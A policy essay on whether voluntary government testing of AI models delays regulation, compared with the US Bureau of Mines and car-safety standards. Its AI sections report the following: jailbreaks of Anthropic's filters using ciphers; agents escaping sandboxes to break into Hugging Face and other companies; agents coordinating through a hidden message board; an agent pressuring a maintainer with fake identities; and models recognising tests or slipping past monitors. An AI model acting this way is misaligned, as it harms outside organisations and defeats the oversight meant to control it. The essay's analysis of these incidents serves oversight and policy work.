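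AISI and CAISI also attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests to its Claude models. They found ways to disguise a request, for example with a cipher. They also found "universal jailbreaks", which are single techniques that defeat the safeguards on many requests. Anthropic improved individual filters and redesigned part of the system. The same collaboration produced the dozen or more weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5's biological safeguards. OpenAI had given AISI a version of the model that did not refuse requests and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations.

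The evidence that these repairs worked comes mainly from the companies. AISI and CAISI could check some of Anthropic's changes by repeating old attacks on each new version of the filters. The claim that ChatGPT Agent was fixed in one day comes from OpenAI itself. AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards in 2026 but could not verify the final version.

The companies also had a commercial reason to fix these flaws, because they were in products the companies were selling or about to sell. They have less to gain from telling outsiders about a flaw in how they run their own experiments, which customers may never hear about.

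### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work through a task alone using software tools. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke into its systems.

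GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research prototype was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI (2026) said in its public updates that it had never intended to release the prototype.

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
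| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking evaluation but advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that an internal software service has been compromised and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
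| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the breach. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board where agents exchanged information, and that 700 joined the attack.

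OpenAI published its account of the break-in eight days after it ended, which is fairly quick. The six weeks before the break-in are more troubling. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

AISI had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to sustain long attacks, and OpenAI cited the results in its first public account. AISI had therefore given fair warning of what such a model could do. But AISI had no role in supervising OpenAI's internal experiments, and neither it nor CAISI could have ordered the company to stop one. OpenAI itself deactivated the prototype after the break-in.

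California law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. SB 53's 15-day deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", as the statute's text on CounselStack shows. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the main kinds of incident that count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights or alters them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
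- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results

The law also covers some deceptive behaviour by models, but only when it occurs outside an evaluation. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The public broadcaster KQED pointed out in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that California does require hacked companies to reveal data breaches. The victim of an attack may therefore have to disclose it even when the company whose model carried it out does not.

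A broader definition might have helped, depending on the deadline. If SB 53 had covered escapes from a sandbox and the deadline had been counted from the alert of 27 June, California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, during the break-in. The 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow would have ended on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. Even then, an official would have had to recognise the danger and have the power to halt the evaluation.

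### Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their environment was real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

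In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that other developers' silence did not prove they had had none. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported the first known case involving Google's AI in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

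Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. The law's definition would leave out a break-in like Google's if it happened during an evaluation and hurt nobody. Without a clear duty to report, disclosure could take months. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the incident became public only when Reuters reported it. OpenAI told Australia in September that its model had entered the health portal in June.

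AISI's incident involved two of the same models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst episode, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

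AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and contained the incident within about an hour. The team relied on general security monitoring because AISI had none designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI published its account on 4 August. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

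The incident also shows how much early testing can miss. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable served to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief. Six weeks later, the extent and severity of Mythos 5's behaviour surprised AISI. AISI could stop its own tests but could not order Anthropic to change or withdraw the model.

AISI changed its testing as a result. When it later tested Astra, it gave the model a similar temptation but used a fake internet connection. It also began adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to its exercises, and planned an outside review by METR.

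### New demands for law

Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of advocacy groups called on Congress to investigate. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for enforceable standards on safety, containment and independent oversight. They also criticised a new industry alliance on AI security because such alliances cannot force anyone to join. Many of the signatories would probably have supported regulation anyway, but the incident gave them a concrete example to cite.

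A Republican senator's reaction is better evidence that opinion had moved. On 5 August, Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about models that companies use only internally. Testing before release is enough for most products, he wrote, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He asked how a "FINRA for AI" might oversee these models. FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Banks's question went beyond Trump's voluntary framework, which deals with models that developers plan to share, but he did not propose a statute.

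On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the homeland security secretary's orders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But its reporting duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI would not have had to report the attack. Lieu and Moran had drafted the bill before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

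In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). A critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff and monitoring would cost smaller developers more and create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. In September, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The incidents explain only part of this change, because OpenAI had already accepted mandatory federal testing in its June blueprint.

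California lawmakers disagreed about whether a stronger law would have helped. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Ro Khanna, a congressman who had opposed SB 1047, did not regret doing so and still preferred federal regulation. SB 53 failed its first major test by the standard in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026). The report describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy and says California must make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

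The British government responded on 7 September, three days after Chi Onwurah's letter, which had also asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) promised £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents. He also pointed to security guidance, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and AISI's continuing work. He announced no new legal duty for AI developers.

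Two points in Narayan's statement support a stronger case for regulation than he made. He said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If so, a legal duty to take those precautions could have worked without any advance in the science of testing. He also said that the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so duties on potential victims, such as the essential service operators covered by the cyber bill, would not be enough.

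Three weeks later Narayan said that testing was not enough and emphasised stronger national defences as the remedy, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026).

### Limits that legal powers could remove

Testing before release cannot protect the public from a model that its developer never plans to release. OpenAI's prototype was such a model, and one of the models in Anthropic's first disclosure was also an internal research model. A law could give inspectors access to models in internal use and require developers to report escapes. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of controls on training and internal use among the ten gaps it identified.

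A regulator could also insist on more time than AISI had with Astra, so that testers could complete more runs. This matters when dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in an average of one in every 1,000 runs, and each run is independent. Testers would have about an 11% chance of seeing an attack in 122 runs, the number in AISI's July exercise, and about a 70% chance in 1,200 runs. Even after a longer test, a developer that runs many thousands of agents could still see attacks that the testers missed.

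In practice, the runs may not be independent. At OpenAI, agents shared information, and in AISI's exercise later agents used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. A tester who runs one agent at a time could miss this kind of cooperation, so access to the developer's usual set-up may be as valuable as extra weeks of testing.

Legal powers could also widen investigations after an incident. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine its agents' behaviour. But according to Mission Local, the investigators agreed to look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. That period excluded the warning signs in May. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation and need not accept those limits.

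Finally, a law could set a minimum standard of containment. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its product guardrails would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. When developers measure a model's hacking ability, they have good reason to turn off the filters that stop it from hacking, but much less reason to turn off the monitoring that would alert staff if it attacked someone else.

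### Limits that would remain under any law

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and its developer may release it based on a misleading result. A model that mistakes the real world for a simulation may do harm that it would otherwise avoid, as some of Anthropic's models apparently did. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A court can order a company to hand over a model and its records, but the records may not show whether the model thought the situation was real.

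Testers often look for answers in a model's chain of thought, but this method is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one set of tests, AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, and recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

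Officials with the power to halt releases could block a model they cannot monitor. This would limit the danger, but they would still need a way to decide which models can be monitored well enough. If their methods were poor, they could block safe models and approve dangerous ones.

Realistic tests are also risky. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. A closed exercise is safer but may underestimate what a model can do, and a capable model may detect that the exercise is artificial. Regulators can decide how much risk a test may create, but they cannot eliminate the tradeoff between realism and safety.

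Mandatory reporting has a similar problem. If developers had to report every sandbox escape, they would have good reason to train models not to escape. But that training might instead teach a model to escape only when it thinks nobody is watching, and the regulator would receive fewer reports either way.

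## Older public testers: the US Bureau of Mines and car crash tests

Government testing of AI models began three years ago, too recently to show whether testers without legal powers hasten or delay binding rules. Two American cases have much longer records. The US Bureau of Mines studied explosions in coal mines for 31 years before its staff had a legal right to enter a mine. The federal car safety regulator sets mandatory standards and also publishes crash-test ratings. In 2017 it cited those ratings and a voluntary promise from carmakers when it refused to start work on a standard.

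### A bureau that could only advise

In the decade before 1910, coal mining killed more than 2,000 Americans a year, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that now enforces mine safety. States regulated their own mines. Congress had passed one modest safety law, in 1891, but it applied only in US territories. It set ventilation requirements and barred operators from hiring children under 12.

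In December 1907, explosions at the Monongah mine in West Virginia and the Darr mine in Pennsylvania killed about 600 people. Two years later, a mine fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259. The historian Mark Aldrich wrote in *The Cherry Mine Disaster of 1909* (1997) that these three disasters together led Congress to create the Bureau of Mines in 1910. But the history *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* notes that a few federal officials had taken an interest in mine safety before December 1907, and concludes that the reform movement began inside the bureaucracy.

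Congress limited the new Bureau to research and investigation. The law, quoted in Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910*, denied its employees "any right or authority in connection with the inspection or supervision of mines". Mine owners could refuse them entry and ignore their advice. Many in the industry did not blame the owners for accidents. In 1905 the trade paper Coal Trade Bulletin blamed 99% of mining accidents on miners' carelessness or negligence, and in 1908 it wrote that legislation could not cure the "perversity of human nature".

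One of the Bureau's first projects was to find out why coal mines exploded. In a typical large explosion, a pocket of gas ignites and the blast stirs up fine coal dust from the floor and walls. The dust then burns and carries the explosion through the mine. Owners could clear the gas with better ventilation, use explosives and electrical equipment that were less likely to ignite it, and spread powdered rock over the coal dust to keep it from burning. *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, a paper on the 1952 law, says that investigators soon discovered the fundamental causes and remedies and told the industry about them.

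### Fewer explosions, but nearly as many deaths

The Bureau later estimated how many lives this had saved. From 1906 to 1910, gas and dust explosions killed 1.059 miners for every million tons of coal. *Progress In Safety In Coal Mining In The United States*, a Bureau circular, calculated that explosions would have killed 13,480 miners by the start of 1934 if that rate had continued. They actually killed 6,373, about 7,100 fewer. The Bureau attributed much of the difference to safer practices in the industry, helped by its own work.

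That estimate probably overstates the Bureau's effect. The years it used for comparison included the Monongah and Darr disasters, so the death rate was likely to fall even without research on explosions. State inspectors may also have reduced deaths. But deaths kept falling. *Thousands Killed By Coal-Mine Explosions In The United States*, another circular, reported an average of 438 explosion deaths a year in 1906–1910, 265 over the 20 years before 1929, and 32 over a four-year period in the 1930s.

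Total deaths fell much less. American Heritage's *1907 Seventy-Five Years Ago* gives an average of 1,900 deaths a year between 1910 and 1940, down from 2,000 or more a year in the previous decade. Even in 1906–1910, explosions caused only about a fifth of the deaths. Most deaths came from smaller accidents, such as roof falls, which seldom made national news.

In 1940, explosions struck at least six mines. The one at Bartley, West Virginia, killed 91 men. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines* drew lessons from that year's disasters about hazards such as gas, coal dust, electricity and blasting, which the Bureau had been explaining for decades. The Bureau had written in its circular that preventing explosions was "by no means a complex problem" and took only sustained effort, but no federal law required mine owners to make that effort.

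### The powers Congress added

Congress gave federal inspectors the powers of a regulator over almost 60 years, each time after miners had died in large numbers.

| Law | Disasters shortly before | Power added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Monongah, Darr and Cherry | None; research and advice only | A right to enter mines |
| 1941 | Bartley and other explosions of 1940 | Obtain access and information | Federal safety rules |
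| 1947 | Centralia, Illinois (111 dead) | Set a standard, for one year | Enforcement |
| 1952 | Orient No. 2, Illinois (119 dead) | Require a fix and halt work | Coverage of small and surface mines; fines for ordinary violations |
| 1969 | Farmington, West Virginia (78 dead) | Penalise every violation | |

The 1947 law shows that a safety standard achieves little without enforcement. It contained the first federal safety code for most coal mines, and inspectors could report violations to the owner and the state. But according to MSHA, the law had no enforcement provisions and expired after a year. Federal inspectors had already reported hazards at Centralia before the explosion there and could not make the owner remove them.

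Under the 1952 act, inspectors could order miners out of a mine when they were in imminent danger, which stopped production. They could do the same if an owner failed to correct a less serious violation, according to MSHA's *Legislative History*. But the act focused on preventing major disasters. It exempted surface mines and any mine with fewer than 15 workers, and state inspectors could enforce the federal standards under state plans.

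The 1969 act ended the state plans. MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act Passed* lists four inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine, compulsory fines for all violations, and criminal penalties for knowing and wilful ones. Miners gained the right to ask for an inspection. Federal rules also covered miners' health for the first time, including black lung, a disease caused by coal dust.

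Deaths in coal mines fell from 260 in 1970 to 133 in 1980, although the industry's workforce grew by about three-quarters. Part of the improvement came from a shift towards surface mining, which is safer. Even allowing for that shift, total deaths fell faster under the 1969 act than in the three decades when the Bureau could only investigate and advise.

### Did the Bureau delay the law?

Congress responded to Monongah by creating a research office, and went no further until it granted a right of entry 31 years later. That delay looks like research displacing regulation. Opponents of regulation also used the Bureau's authority to support their case. Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety* quotes one who asked how Congress could pass a later safety bill when two former directors of the Bureau had said that laws would not reduce the accident rate.

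But for most of those 31 years, Congress probably could not have regulated mine safety in the states. The Supreme Court treated mining as a local activity outside federal control, and in 1936 it struck down a federal coal law partly on that ground. The Court began to take a broader view of Congress's powers in 1937, and Congress passed the first federal inspection law in 1941. The states could legislate throughout and continued to do so after 1900, and there is little sign that the Bureau stopped them.

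The case that the Bureau prepared the way for regulation is stronger for the years after 1937. It had engineers who understood explosions, so Congress did not have to create an inspectorate from nothing in 1941, and the remedies that the later codes made compulsory were already known. But the Bureau's findings did not persuade Congress to act. The paper on the 1952 act describes four decades in which the causes were understood, the industry had the information, and disasters still occurred "with disheartening frequency". The Bureau supplied much of the laws' content and the people to apply them, but disasters largely determined when Congress acted.

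The Bureau's move from research into inspection created a possible conflict of interest, because it was also responsible for developing the country's mineral resources. In 1973 the interior secretary moved enforcement to a separate agency to avoid any appearance of such a conflict, according to MSHA. A government could face the same difficulty if it wants an AI testing institute to help its national industry grow and later gives the institute powers over that industry.

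### Ratings and standards for cars

American car safety has two systems that are easy to confuse because both involve crashing cars or testing their brakes. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards that every new car must meet. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA doesn't approve models before they go on sale. If a car turns out not to comply, its maker can face a recall and fines.

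The ratings come from NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which tests cars beyond the legal minimum and awards up to five stars. A car with a poor rating is still legal. The programme tells buyers which cars are safer so that carmakers compete for stars.

Competition for ratings has usually left some vehicles without the safety technology that the ratings promote. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which set out a new braking standard in 2024, notes that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, while it was part of the ratings programme. About the same share had technology that helps drivers see behind the car while that was in the programme.

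Ratings are also subject to industry pressure. NHTSA planned to add tests for blind-spot warnings, lane-keeping and braking for pedestrians from the 2026 model year. Shepardson (2025) reported that NHTSA delayed the tests by a year at carmakers' request, after their trade group complained that the agency had not published some of the pedestrian test procedures.

### A promise instead of a rule

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In September 2015, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, challenged carmakers to make the system standard equipment. Ten agreed at first. By March 2016, 20 had agreed, and together they sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States, according to IIHS (2016).

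They promised to fit the system to nearly all cars and lighter trucks by the production year beginning in September 2022, and to heavier pickups and vans by September 2025. The promised performance was modest. In track tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour (mph), the system had to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. A car approaching a stationary target at 25 mph could therefore hit it at 15 mph and still qualify.

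NHTSA said the commitment would make emergency braking standard three years sooner than a rule could, and IIHS estimated that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. (Fortune (2016) reported NHTSA's estimate as two years.)

The consumer groups Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen had petitioned NHTSA for a mandatory standard in January 2016, while the carmakers were still negotiating the terms of their commitment. They argued that the technology was ready, that nobody could enforce a promise or a rating, and that the promised performance was too weak. The commitment also left out a third feature, which adds force when a driver brakes too gently. The groups wrote again in May to ask for an answer, and they told a court that NHTSA was ignoring them, according to Law360's *NHTSA Ignoring Automatic Braking Rule Petition, Court Told*.

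NHTSA refused in January 2017, giving eight reasons in its decision (Federal Register, 2017). Several depended on the voluntary measures. NHTSA argued that ratings and the commitment together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and sooner, and that because they were working, there was no evidence of a market failure for a rule to correct. It also wanted its staff to work on other rules first, and said it could write a braking standard later if one proved necessary. It worried that setting requirements too early would hold back a fast-changing technology.

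This is unusually clear evidence of political substitution. Economists have modelled how an industry's voluntary action can persuade a regulator to hold back, but officials seldom state that reasoning in a signed decision. Narayan's references to AISI in Britain and Charlton's in Australia were much vaguer.

Granting the petition would not necessarily have produced an early rule. In October 2015, NHTSA granted a similar petition for heavy trucks, which the carmakers' commitment did not cover. It did not propose a truck rule until July 2023, a month after it proposed one for cars. The comparison is rough because trucks are harder to stop and need different tests. Still, it suggests that NHTSA's slow procedures and changing priorities might have delayed a car standard for years even if carmakers had made no voluntary commitment.

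### What the carmakers delivered

The carmakers kept their promise for cars and lighter trucks. By August 2020, ten had fitted emergency braking to more than 95% of their vehicles, while five had fitted it to fewer than half. Progress on heavier vehicles was more uneven. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* reports that Ford had fitted it to 62% of these vehicles, Fiat Chrysler to 11%, and General Motors and Mercedes-Benz to none. About 90% of the new cars and light trucks built in 2022 had some kind of emergency braking system. According to *IIHS, Consumer Reports*, an article on the car sales site Cars.com, all 20 companies eventually met the commitment, though five, including General Motors and Kia, did so only in 2023.

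The claim that this was three years faster than a rule is plausible but hard to confirm. Congress eventually ordered a standard in November 2021, and NHTSA set a compliance date just under eight years after that. A rule begun in January 2016 on the same timetable would have applied from late 2023, only a few months after the last carmakers met their commitment. NHTSA now wants to add two years to the current timetable. With that extension, the 2016 rule would have applied from late 2025, and the three-year claim would be about right.

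The European Union required the technology by law and finished at about the same time. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) reported that a European law had made emergency braking standard in 2022, along with systems that detect drowsy drivers and warn about speeding. The law applied at first only to newly approved models, but it shows that a legislature could match the speed of the American commitment if it started early enough.

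### The standard that followed

Bills in 2020 and 2021 proposed making emergency braking compulsory, and Congress put a requirement into the large infrastructure law of November 2021. Carmakers had already fitted emergency braking to most new American cars by then, but legislators still thought a rule was necessary.

NHTSA proposed the standard in June 2023 and issued it in 2024. In 2017 it had found ratings and the commitment sufficient, but it now wrote that voluntary measures were meant to "supplement rather than substitute for" mandatory standards. Its two main reasons were that the commitment's tests did not cover speeds above 25 mph, where the great majority of deaths and injuries happen, and that the commitment did nothing for pedestrians, whose deaths had risen from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019. NHTSA doubted that ratings would solve the pedestrian problem quickly, because buyers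 do not benefit directly from a system that protects people outside the car.

| | 2016 commitment | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most vehicles | Production year beginning September 2022 | September 2029; NHTSA proposes 2031 |
| Car ahead | Slow down by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver also brakes |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Avoid contact in daylight and darkness |
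| Top speed at which the system must still work | None set | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| If a company falls short | Bad publicity | Recall and fines |

Voluntary testing had made this standard easier to write. NHTSA based its new test procedures for collisions with a car ahead on those it already used for ratings. Its tests of 2019 and 2020 models showed that many could repeatedly avoid a collision at higher speeds than the ratings required. Because most cars already had the sensors, NHTSA expected nearly all of them to need only better software. It estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year and would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries. If NHTSA had written the standard in 2016, it would probably have had to set weaker requirements or accept higher costs.

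So the commitment helped delay the law and later helped make it stricter. Whether the stricter law was worth the delay depends on how many deaths a stronger early rule would have prevented in the meantime. Nobody can count those deaths, because nobody knows what such a rule would have required.

### A deadline that keeps moving

Carmakers resisted the standard from the start, asking for up to eight years to comply and objecting to the requirement to avoid all contact. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the industry's trade group petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider. That November NHTSA made small changes but left the standard largely intact, a decision the group's president called "disastrous". The group sued on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. The court put the case on hold at the new administration's request.

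On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 date still stands. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says the technology has not progressed as much as expected. In early ratings tests of 2025 models, cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

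Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because the industry had already had more than five years' notice. Its president, Cathy Chase, found it confounding that the government was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving carmakers more time to meet the braking standard in ordinary cars. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that two years of full compliance would save more than 700 lives, though some carmakers will probably meet the standard early.

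The earlier tests showed that the required performance was possible, and the new ones show that many cars on sale do not yet achieve it reliably, so the two sets of tests conflict less than they seem to. This gap is a reason to doubt that carmakers would meet the standard unless required to, but NHTSA treats it as a reason to give them more time. Neither set of tests shows whether three more years would be enough.

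### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI

Before 1941, the Bureau of Mines depended on mine owners' cooperation, much as AISI and CAISI depend on developers' cooperation. Crash testers do not need carmakers to cooperate, because they can buy cars from dealers. An AI tester can likewise pay for access to a public model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased version or one without refusals, because neither is for sale.

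Both older cases also show that a voluntary measure can work against the danger it targets and still not prevent most of the harm. The Bureau studied explosions, but most mining deaths came from other accidents. Carmakers met a crash test at 25 mph, while most deaths occurred at higher speeds. Trump's executive order has a similar limit because its threshold is based on hacking.

Disasters drove the mining laws, and the AI incidents of 2026 had a comparable effect on British committees and the Australian government. Emergency braking became law without a disaster like the Monongah mine explosion, because road deaths were high enough every year to justify the rule and legislators could attach it to a large bill. AI has no such annual toll, so its regulation may depend more on shocks, as mining law did. Congress had several chances to learn from mine explosions, which were terrible but local,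 whereas the worst AI accidents that testers worry about might not be local.

Voluntary AI testing is also harder to judge because there is no death toll to measure it against. The Bureau could calculate deaths per ton of coal, and NHTSA could calculate that its standard would cost less than $700,000 for each life saved. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AISI's tests or for a rule requiring companies to submit to them. If an AI regulator had to show a market failure with the kind of evidence NHTSA wanted in 2017, it might have to wait until people were hurt.

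Coal dust burns the same way every year, so the Bureau's early advice was still correct in 1940, but AI models change within months. NHTSA said in 2017 that a new rule, including the research behind it, often takes six to ten years to take full effect. Developers would release several generations of models in that time. But more than five of the nearly eight years in the braking timetable were for carmakers to redesign their vehicles. An AI developer doesn't need to retool a factory to report an incident or monitor its agents during a test, so those duties could start much sooner.

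The largest difference between car testing and AI evaluation may be that cars have agreed tests. NHTSA specifies the size, posture and radar reflection of the dummy pedestrian that a car must avoid, and carmakers still argued over whether the test was fair. A frontier model can also recognise a test without anyone having designed it to, as Astra sometimes seemed to. A braking system would behave differently in a test only if someone programmed it to cheat, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars' emissions tests.

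## Experiments and models on whether voluntary measures reduce demand for law

In 2017 NHTSA refused to start work on a braking standard partly because carmakers had promised to fit automatic brakes anyway. No one can observe what it would have decided without that promise, but survey experiments can compare people who have heard of a voluntary measure with people who have not. Economists have also modeled when companies profit from acting before the legislature does.

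### Voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran the experiments closest to the displacement argument, reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They tested voters, activists and government officials, all groups that press for environmental rules, and reached the activists through Audubon, the American bird conservation society. In all three groups, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies reduced demand for much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

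The result for officials matters most for political substitution, because an official who loses interest in a law may be the person who would have drafted it. A voter's loss of interest makes it easier for a minister to drop the law.

The finding about participation fits the carmakers' commitment, which nearly the whole industry joined. CAISI has no announced agreement with Meta, so CAISI's testing should weaken demand for a law less, if people notice that Meta is missing.

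In November 2020 Switzerland held a referendum on making Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), by Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, used the referendum to study how support for such a law changes when companies act on their own, and concluded that it can fall. The proposal won 50.7% of the vote and failed only because most cantons rejected it. The vote was so close that even a small shift in opinion could have changed the popular result.

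Voluntary action might also increase demand for law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) sets out both possibilities. People may decide that companies are handling a problem well enough, or a company's action may make them see for the first time that the problem needs regulation. For example, a shopper who notices that a supermarket has switched to cage-free eggs may start to think that cages should be illegal. The second effect is plausible for AI testing, because a government that sets up an institute to look for biological and hacking risks tells the public that those risks are worth looking for.

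### A mild policy beside a carbon tax

Governments can offer modest measures too. Researchers in the United States ran six experiments, mostly about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a much milder policy under which power companies would enrol customers in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. In the early experiments, some respondents could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could choose the tax, the green default, both or neither. The second group was less likely to choose the tax, even though they could have chosen both policies.

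| Experiment | Respondents | Support for the tax alone | Support when a milder policy was also on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as more costly to households | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax, new respondents | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, with a pension policy as the milder option | 400 | 44% | 44% |

Chance could explain the differences in the second and third rows. The average effect across all the climate experiments was about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small to moderate.

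The pension row rules out the explanation that people merely disliked adopting two policies at once, because a pension policy would then have reduced support for the tax as well. The milder policy reduced support for the tax only when it dealt with the same problem. By analogy, a testing institute might weaken support for a law on dangerous models without affecting support for one on AI and copyright.

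Expertise did little to prevent this effect. The researchers also surveyed 641 alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job connected with policymaking. Support for the tax was 76% among those who considered it first and 59% among those who considered the green default first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the default.

In the last experiment, the researchers prevented the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when respondents considered it first and 60% when they considered the default first. But when the researchers explained that the default would achieve little, support was 72%, and respondents liked the default about as much as before. Explaining that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well.

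This suggests that political substitution depends partly on how a government presents its testing. A message like Sunak's "peace of mind" speech might weaken support for a law, while AISI's letter to Burnham was closer to the researchers' explanation. But the respondents made hypothetical choices in a few-minute survey, and voters who hear about AI safety from campaigners, companies and ministers for two years may react differently.

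### What people think about AI rules

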